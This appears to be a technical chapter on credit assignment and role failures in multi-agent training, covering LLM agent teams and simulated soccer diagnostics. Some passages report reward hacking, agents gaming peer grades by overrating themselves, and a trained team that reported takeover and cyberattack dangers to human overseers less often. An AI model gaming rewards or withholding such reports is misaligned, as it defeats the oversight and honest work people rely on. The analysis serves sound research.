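*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of idleness. It studies ReMA, an existing method that trains two agents to take turns. A meta-thinking agent breaks the problem into steps and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both agents are the same network, given a different prompt for each role.

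In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent did the whole calculation itself, but it overlooked the second E and got 2,520 instead of 1,260. The reasoning agent replied with a blank, then repeated 2,520 as the final answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured laziness by blocking the model from using one agent's message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. A small change means the message had little influence. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the meta-thinking agent's grew. The measure doesn't show whether a message was useful, because a misleading message can also change what follows.

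Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after it, a difference of three problems. A new prompt instructed the meta-thinking agent to leave the final calculation to its partner and instructed the reasoning agent never to give an empty reply. This narrowed the gap in influence and raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

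### Does the training formula favour short conversations?

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of ReMA's training formula. ReMA divides each attempt's advantage by its number of turns, to stop long conversations from dominating. Suppose half the attempts are right, so that a right attempt has an advantage of 1 and a wrong one −1. Each turn then receives:

| Attempt | Two turns | Four turns |
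|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Training reinforces each turn of a short correct attempt twice as strongly as each turn of a long one. An agent that leaves its turn blank tends to end the conversation sooner. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others.

This explanation is incomplete. The paper states that short wrong attempts are penalized less, but its formula penalizes them more, as the table shows. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, the two effects cancel on average. If one length succeeds more often, the division changes how fast the team moves toward that length, but not which length it favours. A few lucky short attempts could still lead the team to favour short attempts, because each of their turns carries more weight.

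Overlap between the two agents' jobs may also contribute. The agents share a network, so the meta-thinking agent can solve the problem itself, and ReMA's original prompt does not forbid it. A reasoning agent with nothing to add then loses no reward by staying silent.

### The remedy and its results

Their alternative, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by turns and adds two signals to the advantage of each step:

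step advantage = outcome advantage + 0.1 × influence + 0.1 × restart

The method rescales all three to comparable sizes. To estimate influence, it compares how likely the next message is with and without the present one, then averages over messages with nearly the same meaning. Zhang and colleagues call this "Shapley-inspired", although it does not average over groups of agents. The order of subtraction in the published formula would give influential messages a lower score, so the sign is worth checking when reimplementing it.

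The restart signal lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and begin again. Using it earns a reward of 1 if discarding them makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the reverse. The model first learned to restart by training on examples with deliberately inserted errors, and this extra data may account for part of the improvement.

The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of mathematics problems, for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

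| Model size | Untrained team | One model trained alone | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.6% | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 55.4% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

ReMA's teams did worse than a single model trained alone, while Dr. MAMR's did better. Some of the largest gains come from small tests such as AIME24, where the largest Dr. MAMR team solved eight of the 30 problems and the ReMA team solved four. On MATH500 and GSM8K, the two test sets with the highest scores, the largest single model scored slightly higher than the Dr. MAMR team.

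Zhang and colleagues also removed each part of the remedy from the 7-billion-parameter team. Averaged over four of the sets, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.0% without the correction for turns, 43.6% without the influence signal and 47.2% without restarts, so correcting the formula is not enough on its own.

A separate reward for every turn did not help either. When the researchers took that reward from a model trained to judge mathematical steps, training collapsed after 30 steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, meaning the agents found ways to score well without doing better work.

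### Agents that do a teammate's job

A shared reward can also raise accuracy while the division of work breaks down. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, call this "role drift". In their first system, a decomposer splits a question into simpler ones and a much smaller model, the solver, answers them. The only reward is for a correct final answer.

As accuracy rose, the decomposer increasingly put the answer into its sub-questions, so the solver only had to copy it. The share of sub-questions containing the answer rose from 14% to 60%. The reward did not penalize the decomposer for doing the solver's job.

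The second system has a reader that should answer yes-or-no questions from a retrieved passage. Cao and colleagues swapped the passage for one that implied the opposite answer and checked whether the reader changed its reply. The reader followed the evidence 86% of the time before reinforcement learning and 54% afterwards, close to the 51% expected from a reader that ignores passages. It had learned to answer from memory, which was often safer because the retrieved passage was sometimes wrong.

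Whether this is a failure depends on the designer's aim. If the designer only needs correct answers now, the agents have found a good solution. But a reader that relies on memory will give wrong answers when the documents change, and a decomposer that solves the problem itself leaves no subproblems for cheaper models.

The proposed remedy, Role Anchor, works somewhat like a reward for holding a position in soccer. For each possible next token, it compares the agent's predictions with and without the role prompt:

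effect of role = log(probability with role prompt) − log(probability with neutral prompt)

Training then subtracts a penalty if this effect drifts from the value it had before reinforcement learning. The agent can still improve at its task, but the prompt has to keep steering it in the same way. The method therefore assumes that the untrained model already followed its role reasonably well.

With the penalty, both systems stayed close to their original roles but lost some accuracy. The decomposer's system lost 86% of its gain from training. Some of that loss could have occurred because the penalty prevented legitimate learning, although Cao and colleagues' analysis of the updates suggests that the penalty mainly redirected learning away from drift.

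Agents can also drift from their roles without any training. *ATC* (2026) presents a method for enforcing roles during conversations, and its pilot analysis found that agents that left their role often took on another agent's. A designer should therefore compare the agents' behavior before and after training when deciding whether to blame the reward.

### Comparing the answer with and without the Thinker

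*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* tests two alternatives to the shared reward in a simpler team. A Thinker writes out its reasoning once, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The first alternative, CCPO, also has the Solver attempt each problem alone and gives the Thinker a difference reward:

Thinker's credit = result of the team − result of the Solver alone

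The Thinker's credit is 1 if only the team is right, −1 if only the lone Solver is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The method then rescales this credit. The Solver can't be credited the same way, because removing it would leave no answer to check. Its reward is a weighted mixture of the team's result and the result it gets alone, with more weight on the team's result if the Thinker has been useful in the past.

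Subtracting the result of the Solver's lone attempt from the Thinker's reward changes only the noise in training, not its average direction, because that attempt does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. The same is true of subtracting COMA's baseline. Giving a redundant Thinker a credit of 0 therefore does not, on average, discourage free-riding any more than the reward without the subtraction would.

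Comparing the team's result with the lone Solver's may even add noise, because GRPO already subtracts the group's average. If the team solves a problem 61% of the time and the lone Solver 56%, the team's result has a variance of 0.24, while the difference between the two results has a variance of 0.48 if the attempts are independent. CCPO can still differ from a shared reward in practice because of the rescaling and the Solver's separate reward.

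The table gives accuracy on MATH500. The last three rows use GSPO, a method related to GRPO, and include the second alternative, SEPO.

| Team | Training method | Shared reward | CCPO | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | GRPO | 60.0% | 61.0% | – |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | GRPO | 51.8% | 53.4% | – |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | GRPO | 75.4% | 77.6% | – |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | GRPO | 78.0% | 79.4% | – |
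| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | GSPO | 57.8% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | GSPO | 87.0% | 84.4% | 87.0% |
| Olmo 3 with Qwen2.5 | GSPO | 87.2% | 87.0% | 87.4% |

CCPO's largest gain here is 2.2 percentage points, or 11 problems, and each result comes from a single training run. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, though the differences in all four GRPO comparisons are in the same direction. The two strongest teams gained nothing from CCPO, perhaps because their Solvers needed little help.

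With the other four problem sets included, CCPO beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons under GRPO. Under GSPO, it won seven of 15, tied three and lost five. On the 40 problems of AMC23, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 team got five fewer right with CCPO than with the shared reward. The comparisons did not control for the extra computation CCPO uses for the lone attempts.

In the same paper, removing the Thinker from three trained teams lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so these Thinkers did contribute. Without the same test on teams trained with a shared reward, it is unclear whether CCPO made the Thinkers more useful.

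### Letting agents grade each other

SEPO has each agent grade both itself and its partner. The method averages the two grades for each agent, then divides the agent's average by the sum for the pair to get its share of the credit. Its reward is:

- 1 + 0.2 × (share − usual share) if the answer is right
- −1 − 0.2 × (share − usual share) if the answer is wrong

An agent's usual share is its average share across the team's attempts at the same problem. Because shares lie between 0 and 1, the grades can change a reward by at most 0.2, and the reward for a wrong answer is always negative. A larger share raises the agent's reward when the answer is right and lowers it when the answer is wrong.

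SEPO did better than the shared reward in six of 15 comparisons, tied in six and did worse in three. This is too little evidence to show that the grades identify who contributed.

The paper warns that agents may exploit the grades but does not test this. Agents gain nothing by praising each other, because the formula uses only the ratio of the grades, but an agent can gain by overrating itself and underrating its partner. Suppose the method weights self- and peer-grades equally, and both agents normally grade themselves and each other 0.6. If the Thinker instead grades itself 1 and the Solver 0.2, its share rises from 0.50 to 0.67, which increases its reward by up to 0.033 when the answer is right.

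If the Thinker does this in every attempt, its usual share rises too and the gain disappears. But it still gains if it praises itself when it expects the answer to be right and the Solver when it expects the answer to be wrong. If training reinforces the grades along with the rest of the text, the grades may come to measure confidence in the answer instead of each agent's contribution. A designer could avoid this by having agents outside the team assign the grades.

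### Other rewards in use

Of the 51 works that Zhang's survey classifies by reward type, 15 use a mixture, 10 use a shared reward and only 3 use role-specific rewards. The survey covers a selection of works and does not represent the whole field. The survey describes MALT as a role-specific system, in which separate models score the steps taken in each role. SHARP estimates each agent's Shapley value from samples and also rewards tool use. Its calculation assumes a fixed team, so it does not directly cover teams that create new agents while they work.

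The survey's main example of a mixture is the Kimi system from the company Moonshot. An agent called the orchestrator divides a task among helpers, and its reward is

task result + λ₁ × speed-up from parallel work + λ₂ × helpers that finish

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The second term encourages the orchestrator to use helpers at all. On its own, it could lead the orchestrator to create useless ones, much as a soccer player might collect touches, so the third term pays only for helpers that complete their work. Moonshot reduces both weights to zero during training. According to Zarov and colleagues, it also trains only the orchestrator and leaves the helpers unchanged, because credit among them is ambiguous and joint training is unstable.

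An individual reward can depend on each agent's own answer. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) scores an agent's answer from 0 to 1 before and after it consults another agent. Rewarding only the improvement would give nothing to an agent that stayed right. The paper therefore uses half the improvement plus half the new score, which gives 0.5 for staying right, 1 for correcting a wrong answer and −0.5 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. An agent receives no reward for helping its partner.

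### What to pay a checker for

Some teams include a checker, which can approve an answer or object and trigger a revision. Suppose 80% of first answers are right, and revision corrects half of the wrong answers but makes a fifth of the right ones wrong. The team is then right 80% of the time if the checker always approves and 74% if it always objects. A checker that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will therefore learn from the team reward to approve everything.

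If the checker instead earns 1 for every wrong answer it objects to and loses nothing for false alarms, it will object to everything. If it loses 1 for each false alarm, it will object only when it estimates that an answer is more likely wrong than right. The team benefits from an objection whenever the chance of a wrong answer is above about 29%. A penalty of 0.4 for each false alarm gives the checker the same threshold.

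In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), one model plays three roles: an Actor translates a task into a formal planning language, a Judge is trained to predict the score that a planning program will give the translation, and an Editor makes repairs. If the Judge's reward depends only on the accuracy of its prediction, leaning toward approval or objection does not increase that reward. The designer still has to choose the score below which the Editor should act.

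The planning program also gives the Judge an outside standard. Zhang warns in a survey that when a judge and the agent it assesses come from the same family of language models, they can drift together until the judge's reward is uninformative. CriticLean, one system described in the survey, trains its critic on results from a formal proof checker rather than on another model's opinion.

### One reward for nine agents

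A shared reward can work in a larger team, as Zarov and colleagues showed with their model Avalon-M1-Mini. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, assign their roles and dismiss them. All the agents share one network with 120 billion parameters, and every token they write receives the same advantage. A time limit encourages them to work in parallel.

After training, the team scored 39.0% on a difficult test of mathematical proofs, while the same model working alone scored 23.8%. The team did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average advantage of 3.6 percentage points. When the model working alone could write as much text as the team, it recovered about four fifths of the gain but took about three times as long.

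The agents also learned to check each other's work without a specific reward for it. The share of attempts that included a review rose from 40% to 67%. Plans shifted from splitting software by component toward separating building, testing and reviewing. These changes suggest that a division of work can develop under a shared reward, though they do not show that all nine agents contributed.

The agents became worse at one necessary job, reporting danger to human overseers. In two tests, one involving a takeover of control from humans and the other a cyberattack, they kept refusing to take part but reported the danger less often as training progressed. In a third test, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the decline occurred because training never rewarded reports to people outside the team, but they have not isolated the cause.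 They plan to test a reward for such reports.

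## Testing a trained team for idle players and undefended goals

A team can win most of its matches even though one player does nothing or the goal is often undefended. To find such faults, a designer can save copies of the team during training and test them with learning switched off, so that the players do not change during a comparison. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes such tests on simulated predators and prey, each lasting 500 episodes. The trained agents made a random move 10% of the time, as they had at the end of training. As a check, the researchers repeated each test with agents that always made their best move.

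### Goals at both ends

The designer should first record goals scored and goals conceded separately, because a strong attack can hide a weak defence. *TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports the average goals and goal difference of several teams in Google Research Football, a simulator with eleven-a-side matches. Subtracting the goal difference from the goals scored gives the goals conceded.

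| Team | Scored | Goal difference | Conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | 3.42 | 2.27 | 1.15 |
| TiKick, an earlier trained team | 1.79 | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| The simulator's built-in program | 0.52 | −1.06 | 1.58 |

TiZero's goal difference was 1.56 better than TiKick's even though it conceded slightly more, so its whole advantage came from attack. TiZero's goalkeeper followed hand-written rules, so the 1.15 goals the team conceded don't measure a learned keeper's performance.

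Each trained team's goal difference had a standard deviation of about 2 across matches, so the average has a standard error of 0.2 over 100 matches and 0.1 over 400.

### Rewards that rise without results

Next, the designer can plot each player's reward during training beside the team result. Suppose a keeper's reward rises from 0.1 to 0.8 per match while the goal difference stays at 0.5. The keeper has learned to earn reward for something that does not help the team. Plotting each term of the reward separately will show which one is responsible. For example, the bonus for touches might account for the whole rise while the terms for goals stay flat.

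Early in training, a gap between rising rewards and flat team results is normal, because players collect shaping rewards before they can score. It becomes a warning sign if it lasts. The designer should measure team results against fixed opponents, because in self-play the goal difference stays near zero even when the team is getting much better. If the mixing weight changes during training, the reward plot should use one fixed weight, or the reward may rise only because its formula has changed.

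### Removing one player at a time

To look for idle players, the designer replaces one player at a time with an inactive one and measures the change in the team result. The table gives made-up results for a team of four, with 400 matches per row.

| Inactive player | Scored | Conceded | Goal difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.80 | – |
| Striker | 1.05 | 1.25 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
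| Midfielder | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Defender | 1.97 | 1.25 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| Keeper | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

If the goal difference has a standard deviation of 2 per match, the standard error of each change is √(2²/400 + 2²/400), or about 0.14. The striker and the midfielder clearly contribute. The defender's change could plausibly be anywhere from −0.36 to +0.20, so the defender may be helping, idle or getting in the way. By the earlier formula, detecting a true change of 0.08 would take about 5,000 matches per row. Using the same starting positions and random events in both sets of matches would reduce that number.

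The choice of substitute for the missing agent also affects the result. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) compared substitutes that do nothing, move at random or copy the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. One test used Harvest, a game in which six agents pick apples and a tree stops producing if they strip it bare. The random and copying substitutes stripped trees, so the team lost reward through their actions as well as through the missing agent's absence. Estimates of an agent's contribution made with inactive substitutes differed from those made with copying substitutes by an average of 73 units of reward, while the whole team earned about 450. Heuillet and colleagues judged the inactive substitute the most faithful.

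In soccer, an inactive keeper on the goal line still blocks some shots, so removing it from the pitch is needed to measure everything it contributes. In both tests, part of the drop in performance may come from teammates that never trained with a missing player and keep passing to the keeper.

### What a small change can mean

In Harvest, five of the six agents contributed about equally, and the sixth contributed almost nothing. It wandered without picking apples and sometimes ran into the edge of the map. When Heuillet and colleagues removed it, the team's reward stayed at about 450. They suggest that the map was too small for six agents, in which case the sixth was redundant rather than lazy. Removing one of the other five and continuing training would help test this explanation. A redundant agent should take over the missing agent's work, while an agent that never learned to pick apples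 may keep wandering.

Removing players in pairs can reveal redundancy without more training. Suppose a team has two defenders, and removing either one worsens its result by 0.08 goals per match. If removing both worsens it by 0.90, each defender covers for the other and the team needs at least one of them. If removing both worsens it by only 0.16, neither does much against these opponents.

The keeper in the table needs a different check. Its team conceded only 0.10 more goals without it, but the opponents may rarely have shot from a distance. Against a team that often does, the keeper might reduce the goals conceded from 3.5 to 1.5. Its small contribution in the original test would then be due to weak opponents.

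A player may also free-ride, relying on a teammate's work. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that free-riding occurs in many standard test tasks and severely weakens agents' performance with new partners. Agents trained to be more cautious about how their partners might behave put in more effort and adapted better. The predator tests include a similar check, pairing each trained predator with a random partner and with one from another training run. In soccer, the new partner should have the same job as the old one, because two keepers from different runs would play badly together even if both were excellent.

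*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) proposes a test for player networks that first estimate readable facts, such as each player's position, and then use them to choose an action. The tester overwrites a player's estimates about itself, for example with zeros, and measures how much the team reward falls. If it does not fall, the paper classes the player as lazy. But a redundant player would give the same result, so this test needs the same follow-up as removing the player. Overwriting the player's estimates about a teammate instead tests whether the player takes that teammate into account.

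### Where players stand and what they do

To check for role confusion, the designer can divide the pitch into zones and record how long each player spends in each one, with separate totals for when its team has the ball and when the opponents do. The designer can also count each player's shots, passes, tackles and saves in each zone.

Averages can mislead when players swap jobs. If two players swap at half-time, each spends half the match in defence and half in attack, so their maps look identical even though at every moment one of them was defending. The designer should therefore also count how many players are doing each job at each step. If the goal area contains one player for 70% of the time the opponents have the ball, two players for 10% and nobody for 20%, the team may have a problem during that 20%, whichever player is supposed to be there.

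### Social entropy

A diversity measure summarises how much the players differ. Balch (2000), in *Hierarchic Social Entropy*, sorts players into groups with the same policy and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the players in group i. This is Shannon's information entropy, so the result is in bits. For four players in groups of one, one and two, the shares are ¼, ¼ and ½:

H = ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5

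| Groups among four players | Social entropy |
|---|---|
| All four alike | 0 |
| Three and one | 0.81 |
| Two and two | 1 |
| Two, one and one | 1.5 |
| All four different | 2 |

Balch's individually rewarded soccer robots, which all became forwards, scored 0, and the teams with the team reward scored 1.5.

The measure ignores the size of the differences. It worked for these robots because each had only nine possible policies. Balch's foraging task had more than 3,000, so nearly every robot is slightly different from the others and every team gets the maximum score.

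To correct this, Balch compares two players' actions in each situation, scoring 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are different. Balch then averages the scores, giving more weight to situations the players encounter often. Suppose a keeper and a striker act differently only when the opponents have the ball. If the opponents have it in 60% of the keeper's recorded steps and 40% of the striker's, the difference between the two players is 0.5.

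Hierarchic social entropy is the area under the curve of H against h, for h from 0 to 1, where H is calculated after grouping players who differ by no more than h. Suppose three players are identical and a keeper differs from each of them by 0.6. H is 0.81 until h reaches 0.6 and 0 after that, so the area is about 0.49. If the keeper differed by only 0.05, the area would be about 0.04, although the simple measure would still be 0.81.

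Balch's method requires policies that always choose the same action in the same situation. For neural networks, a designer can instead measure distances between pairs of policies, as Bettini and colleagues did in soccer. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) arranges such distances in a table before reducing them to one number. The table is often more useful because it shows which player is different.

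High diversity does not show that the roles are useful. A team with two forwards, one defender and one player that stands in a corner has a diversity score of 1.5, the same as Balch's winning teams. His foraging robots were most diverse before training, because each started with a different random policy. After training, the more diverse foraging teams performed worse, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between diversity and performance.

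A designer can test whether a difference in behaviour between two teammates matters by replacing one player's policy with a copy of the other's. If the team does just as well with a second striker in place of its defender, the defender's different behaviour was not helping against the opponents used in the test.

### Attacks that meet no defender

Counting defensive gaps directly is more reliable than counting goals conceded, because weak opponents may miss an empty goal. An attack could count as exposing a gap if an opponent has the ball within 25 metres of the goal and no defending player is close enough to block a shot. If this happens in 12 of 200 attacks, the rate is 6%, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. If it never happens in 200 attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

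Ordinary matches may contain few dangerous counter-attacks, so the designer can create more by starting play just after the team has lost the ball upfield, with its players out of position and two opponents running toward its goal.

A search can find difficult starting positions automatically. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count an episode as a failure if its total reward falls below a threshold, such as the cutoff for the worst 5% of ordinary episodes. Their genetic search repeatedly selects the starting positions with the lowest rewards, then combines and alters them to produce new ones. In a task where four agents had to spread out over several landmarks, the failure rate was 5% from random starts and 27% from the starts the search tried. A designer of soccer agents could search in the same way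 for starting positions that lead to unopposed attacks, within the range of positions that occur in real matches. Because the search favors difficult starts, its failure rate does not estimate how often the team will fail in a match.

Gross and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no simulation: disagreement between the agents' estimates of their return. Agents with the same reward should expect about the same return from the same situation. In a task where one agent directs another, selecting the starts where the estimates disagreed most raised the failure rate from 5.0% to 10.9%, and combining this with the genetic search raised it to 18.2%.

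The sign was much less reliable elsewhere. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, using it to select starts made no difference, because the starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in reward. With three agents sharing a network in the landmark task, the selected starts led to fewer failures than random ones, and the same happened with several partly trained teams. The sign is also unsuitable for a keeper and a striker with different role rewards, because they should expect different returns.

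The test opponents should include some that the team never met in training, such as one that shoots from a distance and one that waits to counter-attack. Beating the strongest opponent is not enough, because the team may still lose to a weaker one. Lin and colleagues point out that in football, team A may beat team B, and B may beat team C, yet A may still lose to C.

If a new opponent exposes a gap, the designer can add that opponent to the training pool. Later in training, TiZero chose opponents with probability proportional to (1 − p)², where p was its chance of beating them. It was therefore 25 times as likely to choose an opponent it beat half the time as one it beat 90% of the time.

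### A goalkeeper that comes out

A keeper can be far from its line even when its reward is well chosen. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026), researchers at Electronic Arts trained the goalkeeper's positioning for the video game EA SPORTS FC 25. The trained keeper moved forward early when a striker approached, and a professional goalkeeper praised it for looking for chances to "steal ground as the striker enters the box". The game's existing hand-written keeper waited on its line in the same situation and conceded.

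The professional advised the keeper to "close the space" when facing a lone striker. With two strikers the decision is harder, because a keeper that rushes at one may leave the goal open if that striker passes to the other. Training included this situation and corner kicks where the keeper had to choose between coming for the ball and waiting for a shot.

In a scenario not used for training, the trained keeper saved 73.5% of 2,000 shots, and the hand-written keeper saved 65.6%. Results varied by only about one percentage point across five training runs, so this is good evidence of an improvement. Against an experienced human player, the trained keeper conceded in 25.3% of short games and the hand-written keeper in 29.1%. Each keeper played at most 400 games, so that difference could be due to chance.

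The third test was a set of 344 situations with conditions written by experts. The trained keeper passed 91.5% and the hand-written keeper 94.0%, but the team had originally written the tests for the hand-written keeper. Whenever testers find a new problem, they add a test for it so they can check later versions for the same fault.

Correcting one fault can bring back another. The researchers retrained the keeper on three difficult situations in turn, mixing new experience with old. The table shows the keeper's success rate in each.

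| Situation | Before retraining | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Second | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Third | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

Retraining on the first situation almost eliminated success in the second, so a designer should repeat the whole set of tests after every change.

The designer can test whether a keeper is right to come out by starting the same play many times and holding the keeper on its line in half of the runs. If the team concedes in 45% of 1,000 runs when the keeper stays and in 30% of 1,000 when it advances, advancing is clearly the better defence. If the results are reversed, the designer still has to count any extra goals the team scores when the keeper advances before deciding that the keeper's reward is flawed.

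### From symptom to change

| Symptom | Likely causes | Distinguishing test | Change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player's reward rises but the team result stays flat | A bonus that the player can collect repeatedly; credit taken from teammates | Plot each reward term, using fixed opponents | Reduce the bonus or make it potential-based; raise the mixing weight |
| A player stands still and its removal changes little | Effort penalty; noisy team reward; a more skilled teammate | Continue training without the penalty; train the player alone | Lower the penalty; use a difference reward; share a network |
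| Removing either of two players changes little | Each covers for the other; neither contributes | Remove both | Keep one as cover, or retrain with fewer players |
| Removing the keeper changes little | Opponents rarely shoot; the keeper saves little | Use opponents that shoot from a distance | Add those opponents to training |
| The team does badly with a new partner in the same job | Free-riding; habits that suit only the old partner | Remove each player from the original team | Vary partners during training |
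| Several players crowd around the ball | Individual reward for being near it; identical policies without player numbers | Calculate each player's reward for staying back; add player numbers | Use a team or role reward; keep the numbers |
| Players swap jobs and leave one undone | No settled assignment; a reward for changing roles | Compare role changes with the rewards that follow | Fix roles until the attack ends |
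| Attacks meet no defender | Too small a penalty for conceding; few counter-attacks in training; missing information | Calculate the reward for retreating; start from counter-attacks; let players see the whole pitch | Raise the penalty; add such starts; add memory |
| The keeper leaves its line | Sound anticipation; too much reward for attacking | Hold it on its line from the same start and compare goals at both ends | Change nothing if the team does better; otherwise reduce its reward for attacking |
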